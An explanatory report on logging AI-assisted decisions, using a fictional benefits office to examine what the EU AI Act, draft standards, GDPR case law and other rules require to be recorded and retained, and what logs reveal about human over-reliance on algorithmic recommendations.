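# Logs of AI-assisted decisions: what must be recorded, how long it is kept, and what it shows about human reliance

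## What a decision log is and why it is needed

Courts, welfare offices, hospitals and employers use software that advises on individual cases. A model takes in data about a person and recommends releasing a defendant, investigating a benefit claim or rejecting a job application, and a member of staff then accepts or changes that advice. For each case, a decision log records what the system recommended, what the staff member decided, and enough of the surrounding facts for somebody else to check both later. An organisation without a log knows its outcomes, but it can't tell how much the software and its staff each contributed to them.

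### Systems that decide and systems that advise

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) defines automated decision-making to include any case where an automated process either produces the decision or produces information on which a person then relies. This covers a benefits system that decides alone, stopping a payment before anyone has looked at the case, as well as one that only recommends, marking the case as suspicious and leaving the payment to a caseworker.

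Data protection law draws a sharper line, based on whether human involvement is meaningful. *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The rules apply if such a decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Under EU guidelines of 2018, which Spain's data protection authority quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, an organisation cannot avoid the rules by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies a computer-generated profile and never influences the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

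The same software can either support a decision or make it, depending on what staff do with it. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, concludes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding. The report gives no figure for how often officers followed HART, though, and frequent agreement could also mean that the tool was frequently right.

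Employers similarly assured the ICO that hiring managers reviewed the scores from recruitment software and picked candidates by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes frequent signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates at all. The written procedure was the same for every applicant, so only a record of what managers opened and clicked could show that low-scoring candidates went through a different process from high-scoring ones.

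### The benefits office

The running example in this report is a fictional benefits office with 20 caseworkers and 10,000 claims a year. Its model recommends "investigate" for 2,000 claims and "pay" for the other 8,000, and a caseworker decides each one. If the caseworkers share the work evenly, each decides 500 claims a year, including about 100 with an "investigate" recommendation.

The recommendation is the answer that the system proposes for one case, here "pay" or "investigate". The company that built the model and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the office, which uses it in its work, is the deployer. Both terms come from the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*). An office that commissioned its own model and ran it under its own name would be both provider and deployer. When the two are separate organisations, the provider knows how the model changed between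 versions, while the office knows what its caseworkers did on a given day.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), a draft from the US standards agency, defines a log as any record of events within an organisation's computing assets. A narrower definition is more useful here, in which a log is a record that a system writes automatically when a defined event occurs. The designers choose these events in advance, such as the model returning a recommendation, a caseworker opening the file or a caseworker pressing "pay". The system doesn't record other events, so an office that logs only the model's outputs and the final payments cannot tell later whether anyone opened the file. A decision record is one log entry, or several linked ones, that connects the system's advice to the person's final decision. A memo that a caseworker writes from memory a week later may be good evidence,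 but it isn't a log because the system didn't write it automatically.

An override is a final human decision that differs from the recommendation. In the office, the caseworker either pays a claim that the model marked "investigate" or investigates one that it marked "pay". Whether an override is good or bad depends on whether the recommendation was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes two kinds of error. Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. Under-reliance means overriding a right one. For example, a caseworker who follows a mistaken "investigate" delays money to an honest claimant, while one who overrides a correct "investigate" pays out money that the office did not owe.

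Agreeing with an AI does not prove that a person relied on it. Raees and Papangelis point out that measuring how often people agree with the AI does not show how its advice influenced them. For example, a caseworker who would have investigated a claim anyway agrees with the model without relying on it.

### Four uses, and the facts each one needs

The office would turn to its log for four quite different jobs.

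| Use | Claims it covers | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing one contested decision | One | The claim data as the model received them; the recommendation; what the screen showed; the caseworker's decision and grounds; the time of each step |
| Investigating an incident | Every claim that the fault touched | Versions of the model and of any outside component; requests and replies; error messages; evidence that nobody has altered the entries |
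| Noticing a change in performance | All claims, over months or years | Inputs and recommendations with dates and versions; how the claims later turned out |
| Checking that human oversight is real | All claims, caseworker by caseworker | Recommendation and final decision side by side; time spent; reasons for overrides; whether the recommendation was right |

A claimant whose payments stopped may appeal eight months later. By then the provider may have updated the model, the claimant's file will have changed, and the caseworker will have decided several hundred other claims. Cobbe and colleagues base their account of what a reviewer needs on English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how a decision was made rather than whether it was right. Courts ask whether the decision-maker considered the relevant information and ignored the irrelevant, and whether they took advice, as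 the law allows, or unlawfully handed over the entire decision. To answer these questions, a reviewer needs a record of the model's inputs and outputs and of what the user saw. Cobbe and colleagues insist that the record show "what actually occurs", because daily practice tends to differ from the manual.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring that a reader be able to understand the decision from a single record made when it was issued. Its cases concern things such as images and registry entries rather than people, but the test suits appeals well because an office that has to reassemble a decision from several databases may find that one has since been overwritten.

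An incident investigation starts from a fault rather than a person. In the European Commission's text, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident ranges from death and serious harm to health to breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Suppose an update causes the office's model to misread dates of birth and mark sound claims "investigate". The investigators have to find every affected claim, including those whose claimants never complained, and work out whether the fault lay in the model, the data feed or a component from another company. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers compliance questions for hiring tools that closely match these needs. It asks whether the log captures each call to an outside AI component, with the version and the output returned, whether an index makes the log searchable, and whether the system detects attempts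 to change or delete entries. Detecting tampering matters because the organisation under investigation will often hold the log.

A model can get worse when rents rise, benefit rules change or a new group of people starts to apply, because it still applies patterns learned from old claims. This can't be seen in any single claim. Cobbe and colleagues suggest reviewing past decisions in sets to look for skew in the model or for discrimination. In the office, the model flags 20% of claims. If that share rose to 30% while the version number stayed the same, the cause would probably lie in the claims or the data feed. The log alone could show the rise, but the office would need the results of its investigations to know whether the extra flags were right. Version numbers also help with human oversight. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks organisations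 to re-examine their oversight arrangements at each update, since a change in the system's logic can make staff training obsolete.

The same checklist gives the most concrete guidance on the fourth use. Under it, organisations should record and analyse every override, document rates of agreement and disagreement, measure how quickly operators react, and audit a sample of decision logs, for example 10%. For the benefits office, that would mean 1,000 claims a year. The EDPS wants the sample to include different kinds of outcome. This matters in the benefits office because nobody appeals against a payment, so an audit that followed complaints would never find a caseworker who approves every "pay" recommendation unread.

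An accurate log can still be useless for this purpose. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may meet part of a legal duty to record yet fail to support any finding that oversight was possible. An entry stating that a caseworker closed a claim at 10:42 proves that someone clicked a button, but not that the recommendation was on the screen or that the caseworker had the authority and time to reject it. However, Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate recording creates privacy risks and overwhelms reviewers with material they cannot use.

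### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan gives the strongest reason to treat checking oversight as an urgent use of the log. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that staff must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. All 41 treat the person as a safeguard against the software's errors. The documents rarely cite evidence that people can fill this role, and Green finds that the vast majority of the research suggests people can't do so reliably.

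Green documents failures both in accepting algorithms' recommendations and in overriding them. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions override their risk assessment tools, frequently to detain people the tools would have released, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning is a popular remedy, but in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green traces much of this to a mismatch between the staff's abilities and their task. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

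An experiment from this year fits his account. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials, and participants saw either its overall advice alone or the advice with further detail and explanations. With the fullest display, participants followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Because the AI was usually right, this greater compliance raised the share of trials in which they responded correctly, by following right advice or overriding wrong advice, from 61.8% to 66.9%. An organisation that tracked only that share would have concluded that its safeguard was improving, even though its staff were catching fewer of the AI's errors.

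People may become less able to catch an AI system's errors over time. In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, social psychologist Spatola (2026) reports that in his own research, systems that give people direct answers were associated with growing reliance, which then left people less able to spot even obvious errors.

Green's case is not conclusive. He cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, in the United States, in which De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and he says that how good human oversight could become is an open empirical question. The experimental evidence is also limited because it comes mostly from people with no stake in the work: 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Trained caseworkers who know their district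 might do better, or they might do worse if they have a backlog.

That uncertainty is a reason to keep records. Laboratory results can't show whether these caseworkers catch this model's mistakes, and neither can a law that presumes they do. Green wants agencies to test staff and algorithm together before adopting the algorithm, and to keep monitoring them afterwards, because the way practitioners use a tool changes over time and depends on local detail. Agencies could, for instance, track overrides to check for racial disparities.

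*State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), a case Green discusses, shows what is missing without a decision log. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of rearrest, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a tool that is not allowed to change any sentence. A note of the intended sentence, made before the judge saw the score, would also have been far better evidence than any later account of what the judge would have done.

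A count of overrides is also not enough on its own. Under European and British guidance, decisions should count as solely automated if staff agree with an algorithm too often, which seems to make frequent overriding a good sign. Green replies that people's overrides typically make decisions worse, so demanding more of them creates only the appearance of quality control. He argues that if an algorithm needs frequent correction before anyone will trust it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. The EDPS checklist treats systems that need frequent intervention in much the same way.

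Green's second complaint is that oversight rules let vendors and agency heads blame the employee who made the final decision. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although by his own admission the system was wrong 96% of the time. A badly designed log would make it easier to shift blame this way, because it would name the caseworker who entered the decision but omit the manager who chose the model and the workload. Cobbe and colleagues note that incomplete records can lead people to look for a problem in the wrong place. Their record-keeping scheme starts well before the first claim arrives, with the reasons for buying the system and the names of those who approved it.

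## What the law requires to be recorded

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest legal duty to build logs into AI systems. The duty applies to high-risk systems, which are mostly AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I), and AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing, credit and public benefits (Annex III). If the benefits office were in the EU, its model would fall under Annex III because the office uses it to decide who receives public assistance. The logging rules mainly concern the system's behaviour, and for an ordinary high-risk system like this one, the Act does not expressly require a record of the caseworker's decision.

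### Article 12, clause by clause

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. This is a design rule, so the provider has to build in logging before it sells the system. A log that ran only during a trial period would not satisfy the rule. The Act does not define an "event", so the provider has to work out what to record from the purposes in the second paragraph.

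One purpose of the log is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. A system presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights more than is acceptable for its intended use. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for when it first showed that the system met the Act's requirements, and that affects whether the system still meets them. If the benefits model began to misread dates of birth, or somebody retrained it on another region's claims, the log should help people notice.

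Logs must also support post-market monitoring, the provider's duty under Article 72 to track how its system performs after sale. They must help deployers meet their own duty under Article 26(5) to monitor the system as they use it. The logging must be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", so a provider can justify a less detailed log for a simple tool than for a system that affects people's income.

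The third paragraph sets a minimum list, but only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. These systems must be able to record four things:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

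The last item refers to Article 14(5), which bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

Even this list leaves out the verifiers' conclusions. If the system matches a passer-by to the watchlist and the police then stop that person, a reader can infer that both officers named in the log confirmed the match, because the law allows no action otherwise. If the police do nothing, the minimum log does not show whether an officer rejected the match or nobody followed it up. Rejected matches are the overrides in this setting, so the log would be least informative about the cases where the officers' checks worked. The law also does not require the log to keep input data from searches that found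 no match, which makes it hard to investigate cases where the system missed someone.

The Act's logging rules are not yet binding. They were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, changed the timetable. According to its preamble, late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Under the amended dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

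### How logging connects to oversight and monitoring

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something they should stay aware of, particularly when the system gives recommendations. Because these duties concern what people are able to do, a system with a clear "override" button could meet them even if nobody recorded its use.

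Under Article 26, the benefits office, as the deployer, would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26(5) would also require it to monitor the model's operation and inform the provider where relevant. If the office had reason to think the model presented a risk, it would have to suspend the model's use. The German engineering association VDE includes this duty among the deployer's oversight tasks.

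The deployer does this monitoring "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The provider therefore has a lot of influence over what the office looks at. For example, the office needs a record of overrides if the instructions require it to review them every month. But if the instructions only require it to watch for error messages and unusual inputs, the office can follow them without ever comparing a recommendation with a decision.

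### Does anyone have to record the final human decision?

For an ordinary high-risk system, the Act contains no express duty to do so. The table sets out the provisions that come closest.

| Provision | Who must act | Main duty | What it requires about the human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12(1) and (2) | Provider | Build in automatic logging of relevant events | Nothing express |
| Article 12(3) | Provider of remote biometric identification | Meet the minimum list | The verifiers' identities, but not their conclusions |
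| Article 14(4) | Provider | Let overseers disregard, override or stop the system | The ability to override, but no record of overrides |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system using the instructions | A record only if the instructions call for one |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Only whatever the log already contains |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Explain certain decisions to affected people on request | An account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

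The best argument for an implied duty to record overrides rests on Article 72, which requires the provider's post-market monitoring to let it evaluate whether the system continues to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include human oversight under Article 14. A provider could hardly evaluate that oversight for years without data on how often people override the system and in which cases. On this reading, an override is an event "relevant for" post-market monitoring, and Article 12(2) already covers it. The argument is stronger where the provider's own risk assessment lists over-reliance as a danger.

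This argument has two problems. When the legislators wanted the log to identify human verifiers, they said so explicitly, and they did this only for biometric identification. Article 72 also lets the provider decide which data are relevant, so the provider might rely on user surveys or periodic tests with staff instead.

In practice, it can be hard to tell which software is part of the AI system. If the caseworker responds to the benefits model's "investigate" recommendation on a screen the provider built, the provider can easily log the response. But the caseworker might read the recommendation on that screen and enter the decision in the office's own payment software. Article 12 applies to the AI system, which probably doesn't include the payment software. The provider could therefore comply fully even if the recommendation and the decision were stored in separate databases with no common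 case number.

Most plausibly, then, a provider that identifies over-reliance as a risk should log the overrides that staff make inside its own product, but Article 12 does not require the office to connect that log to decisions stored elsewhere. No court has tested this reading, because the duties do not yet apply.

The office may still need the connection to explain its decisions. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on the output of most Annex III systems for a decision that significantly affects them. If the office had kept only the model's output, it would struggle to explain the model's role in a claim eight months later. However, Article 86 does not require any particular record, and the office could try to reconstruct the explanation from letters and case notes.

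### Why a compliant log may not be evidence of oversight

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, the July 2026 paper whose main claim appeared in the previous section, makes a formal argument about this gap. It concerns yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether a person could intervene before a decision took effect. A record can answer such a question only if the answer depends on something the record contains. The paper argues that the record must therefore classify events in legally relevant terms and show the relationship between events on which the answer depends.

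Two benefits offices that use the same model could produce identical logs, each showing that the model recommended "investigate" at 10:40 and that a caseworker closed the claim at 10:42. The caseworker in one office may have had the authority to reject the recommendation and enough time to read the file, while a manager in the other had banned overrides that week. Any method that uses only the log must give the same answer for both offices about whether the caseworker could have rejected the recommendation, so it will be wrong about one. To distinguish them, the log would also need to record who had authority to override at 10:42 and how long the caseworker had to use it.

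Under this argument, a log can satisfy Article 12 without providing evidence of the oversight that Article 14 requires, because Article 12 does not expressly call for entries that show authority or an opportunity to intervene. Recording more of the same kind of events, even every mouse movement, would not reveal the manager's ban.

The argument's logic is sound but close to true by definition, since nobody can recover a fact from a record that doesn't contain or imply it. Its practical importance depends on how often real logs lack these facts and whether investigators can find them elsewhere. An inspector may also have access to a written policy on overrides, a staff rota and evidence from caseworkers, which together could show that oversight was possible. The missing facts matter most when these other sources don't exist, or when the people who would supply them have a reason to defend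 the office.

The paper proposes an experiment on the practical question but reports no results. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases, the first using a plain action log, the second a log that also shows how events are connected, and the third a full record that adds legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relationships, the paper's argument would be false or trivial in that setting.

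The argument also covers only findings about particular events and explicitly excludes statistical properties such as fairness. It therefore doesn't cover caseworkers' over-reliance on the model, which is a pattern across hundreds of claims. A record could prove that intervention was possible in every claim without showing that anyone used the opportunity well.

Protecting records against tampering does not fill the gap either. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose signed records for AI agents that write software. They point out that a valid signature shows who produced a record and that it has not changed, but not that the record is complete or true. Their format requires a record to name an accountable owner, but naming the human reviewers is optional. An organisation could therefore produce a valid record of AI-written code that does not identify anyone who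 checked it.

### What the draft standards add

The Act does not define "events", so technical standards will largely determine what ordinary logs contain. Using these standards is voluntary, but providers have a strong incentive to do so, because once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. For logging, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical foundation, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 connects this work to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour under a 1991 agreement between the international and European standards bodies.

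Neither yet gives providers a presumption of conformity. The table below shows where the logging standards and two related documents stand.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Draft, with final publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Technical rules for AI logging | 2026 international edition named; European version still a final draft |
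| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, with German comments due by 7 October 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers | Published |

CEN is one of the two European bodies writing the standards for the Act. Its *prEN 18229-1* (2026) carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. The consultation ran from 28 May to 27 July 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's listing, ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026). If CEN meets its forecast, providers will have the final text about six months before the Annex III duties begin.

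The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. Voting on its draft closed in February 2026, and it had reached the final draft stage by June. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, already lists a 2026 edition, but the European version that would count under the Act remains unpublished.

In the European draft, traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct from automatic logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must allow an authority or provider to verify that the system matched the version originally sold and stayed within its intended purpose. This requirement tests only the system, so a caseworker who approved every recommendation without reading it would not cause a benefits model to fail.

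The draft's examples of events include changes in sensor readings, inputs, accuracy, computing resources, security status and data quality. Its contents list has separate headings for events that point to risks or substantial modifications, and for events that support monitoring by providers and deployers. The only heading about the people who check results, "Natural persons involved in review", is in the part on remote biometric identification. The draft therefore follows the Act in explicitly listing human reviewers only for biometric systems.

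However, its general definition of an event is much broader, covering any change of state or circumstances and any expected change that does not happen. That could cover a caseworker who closes a claim without opening the file. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier version, notes that the draft also includes changes in external factors such as users. A careful provider could use these definitions to justify logging human decisions, but the definitions do not require it.

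The draft international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gives a "user override event" as an example of an event type and lists user overrides among the interactions that logging can involve. Its three categories of trigger for a log entry are normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. According to VDE, the human oversight category covers interventions by users or operators.

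It is less clear whether this would produce a useful decision record. The draft's passages that mention overrides use "can", which in standards indicates only a possibility, rather than "shall", which introduces a requirement. The draft also makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log, which again leaves the choice to the provider. VDE's summary of what logs must capture concentrates on errors, such as error codes, failed operations and recovery steps, with user identities where privacy permits.

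A log that records only interventions also cannot show whether anyone reviewed the decisions that were left unchanged. If the benefits office records only overrides, it has no entry for claims that caseworkers checked and agreed with, or for claims that they approved without looking.

The standard on human oversight could fill some of these gaps. In December 2025, guidance from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), still referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies have since moved oversight into a separate document, prEN 18229-3, on which DIN (2026) was consulting in Germany until 7 October. The split creates a risk that neither standard will adequately cover records of human decisions, because each could leave them to the other.

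EN 18286, the only finished European standard, covers a provider's quality management system, not the contents of a log. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard.

### Two rules that address human intervention directly

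Canada's federal government addresses overrides more directly. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist or replace human decision-makers. Before using such a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the project one of four impact levels. The questions include whether people can override the system's decisions, whether the department has a process for logging overrides, and whether the audit trail identifies the system version and the authorised decision-maker.

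The question about override logs affects a score but does not impose a separate duty to keep them. The assessment adds up points for risk and, separately, for measures that reduce it. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for those measures, the assessment lowers its risk score by 15%. A department could therefore answer "no" on override logging, make up the points elsewhere and still deploy the system. An override log would be most useful at the two highest impact levels, where the directive requires a person to make the final decision. Departments must still consider override logging before the system starts work, and they must publish their results, so outsiders can see the answer.

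UN Regulation 157 sets the approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate a car in certain conditions, mainly on motorways. To be approved, a car with such a system must also have a data storage system that records when the automated system switches on or off. If the driver caused it to switch off, the entry must show whether they used a dedicated control, such as a button, or overrode the system with the steering wheel, brake or accelerator. The car must also record requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and serious failures. Each entry includes the date, time and software version, and the reason for the event where appropriate.

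After a crash, these entries help establish whether the driver or the system was in control, and whether the driver took over voluntarily or because the system requested it. The equivalent record in the benefits office would show whether a caseworker chose not to follow the model's advice or had to decide because the model could not process the claim. Article 12 does not require offices to record this distinction, though most would find it useful.

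Part of the difference is technical. A driver overrides the system through controls that the manufacturer built, so the car can detect the override automatically. The rule for cars also has a clear purpose, because police, insurers and courts need to know who was driving at a particular second. An office decision can take days and involve several people, and the caseworker may discuss a recommendation with a colleague before entering anything. Still, the final choice between "pay" and "investigate" is usually a click in software. If the law required the office to connect that software to the system that made the recommendation, the choice would be no harder to detect than a driver's override.

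Even the car's record, which shows that a driver took over, does not show whether taking over was the right choice. It also cannot show whether a driver who did nothing was watching the road and content with the system's driving, or not paying attention.

### When the human's role decides which law applies

A record of human decisions can also determine which legal rules cover a system. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. These restrictions do not apply if a human really takes the decision.

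The EU Court of Justice examined that boundary in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company for details of the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

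The EU court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, at least for consumer loans. The EU court was also concerned that counting only the lender's final step would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA could then avoid the rules on automated decisions, and the lender would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

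Under *SCHUFA*, a system can fall within Article 22 even when a person makes the final decision, depending on how that person uses the score. The court did not set a percentage above which a lender draws strongly on the score, so whether it does depends on evidence about actual decisions. A lender that could show its staff regularly approved people with poor scores after considering other facts would have a much stronger case than one with only a policy stating that staff make the final decision.

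The judgment does not fit the benefits office exactly, because SCHUFA calculated scores and sent them to other companies, whereas the office runs the model on its own claims. The office would therefore be responsible for both the recommendation and the final decision. But the factual question is similar, because if caseworkers almost always follow the model's recommendations to investigate, without first examining the claim, the office will struggle to argue that a person decided.

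The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the test of "meaningful human involvement" that the ICO applies into UK legislation, as part of the rules that replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not set a minimum review time or a maximum rate of agreement with the system, but it allows the government to make regulations specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

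Unlike the EU, the UK now generally allows solely automated decisions with significant effects, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health information. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the benefits office were in the UK, a claimant whose payments stopped would have these rights only if the caseworkers' involvement was not meaningful. If it was meaningful, the claimant might still have an ordinary right of appeal.

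Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they do not pose a significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A tool that only sorts incoming documents before a person assesses them would be an example. Exempt systems are also not subject to the logging duty in Article 12. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so the benefits model would remain high-risk even if caseworkers frequently overrode it.

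Both the EU and UK versions of the GDPR require an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies with their basic principles, including lawful and fair processing. An office that treats its decisions as human ones therefore needs some evidence that its caseworkers are really making them. The office could not avoid this requirement by keeping no records, and if it had recorded only the recommendations and the payments, it would have little evidence to defend itself.

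## How long records are kept

The AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months. Many disputes last longer than that, so evidence of how a caseworker reached a decision may no longer exist when somebody asks for it. Documents about the system itself must be kept for ten years. American and Korean laws on similar decisions mostly require organisations to keep records for two to five years.

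### The six-month minimum

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that July's amendments postponed these duties but did not change their wording.

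The retention period therefore depends on the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The Act gives no method for calculating the period from the purpose. A provider could reasonably argue that six months is enough for a tool whose mistakes are discovered within days. That argument is much weaker for a model that helps decide who receives public assistance, because people can contest those decisions long afterwards.

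Other laws can lengthen or shorten the period, and the Act specifically mentions data protection law. According to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, a statutory minimum helps an organisation justify keeping personal data for those six months. After that, the organisation has to rely on the system's purpose or on another law. Under the second paragraph of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a provider subject to the EU's governance rules for financial firms keeps its logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. Article 26(6) has a matching rule for deployers.

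The limit to logs "under their control" matters when two organisations each hold part of the record. If the provider runs the benefits model on its own servers, it may hold the inputs and version numbers while the office holds the record of what the caseworker opened. Each has to keep its own part, but neither article requires them to keep their parts for the same period. If the provider deleted its logs after six months and the office after two years, the office would have only its own part of the record for the remaining 18 months. To avoid that, the two organisations would have to agree on a common period in their contract. Like Article 12, Article 26(6) probably doesn't cover decisions stored in separate payment software, so the rules for benefit files would determine how long the office keeps those.

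Several websites misstate these rules. INNOQ's *Article 19* presents as legal text a version that covers only logs the provider controls through a contract with the deployer or by operation of law. The enacted article has no such restriction. Agent Liability EU places the deployer's duty to keep logs in Article 26(5), which concerns monitoring, and wrongly says that public authorities must keep them for at least one year. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page mentions the six-month minimum but not that the period must suit the system's purpose, although the full text below it is correct.

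Automated compliance checks can make the same omission. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) built software that reads organisations' answers to compliance questionnaires and lists the gaps. To check retention, it compares the stated period with six months. The software got every retention case right, while a method based on text similarity scored 0.23 out of 1. The whole test contained only 37 gaps of 15 types. Comparing two numbers is easy to automate because it skips the harder half of the rule, so a benefits system with a six-month period would pass however long its claimants had to appeal.

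### The ten-year rule for documentation

The ten-year period comes from Article 18 and applies only to providers. Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* lists the five kinds of document that a provider must keep available for the authorities:

- the technical documentation
- the documentation of its quality management system
- documents on changes that notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk systems, have approved
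- decisions and other documents that those bodies issued
- the declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system meets the EU's requirements

This list does not include logs of the system's use. The technical documentation includes test logs, but these record the provider's own tests. Eight years after the benefits model went on sale, an investigator could still read how the provider designed and tested it, but might find no record of any claim it had assessed.

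The ten years start when the provider puts the system on the market or into service, not when the system is last used. An office still using an unmodified system in the system's twelfth year could therefore have last month's logs but no guarantee that the original documentation still exists. Article 18 also requires EU countries to decide how the documents will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. Article 19 has no similar rule for logs, so entries on a failed provider's servers could be lost.

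### Periods in other laws

The rules in the table cover different records and count from different dates, so the number of years alone can mislead.

| Rule | Records covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatically generated logs | Suited to the system's purpose, and at least 6 months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | The provider's documentation | 10 years from when the system goes on the market or into service |
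| California employment regulations | Employment records, including automated-decision data | At least 4 years from the record or the employment decision, whichever is later |
| US Regulation B, on credit | The application, the information used to assess it, and the decision with any reasons given | 25 months from telling a consumer the decision |
| Guidance from CNIL, the French data protection authority | Logs of who viewed or changed personal data | Usually 6 months to 1 year |
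| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Records that demonstrate compliance | At least 3 years from the decision for deployers, or from the record's creation for developers |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree | Documents showing the safety measures for high-impact AI | 5 years |

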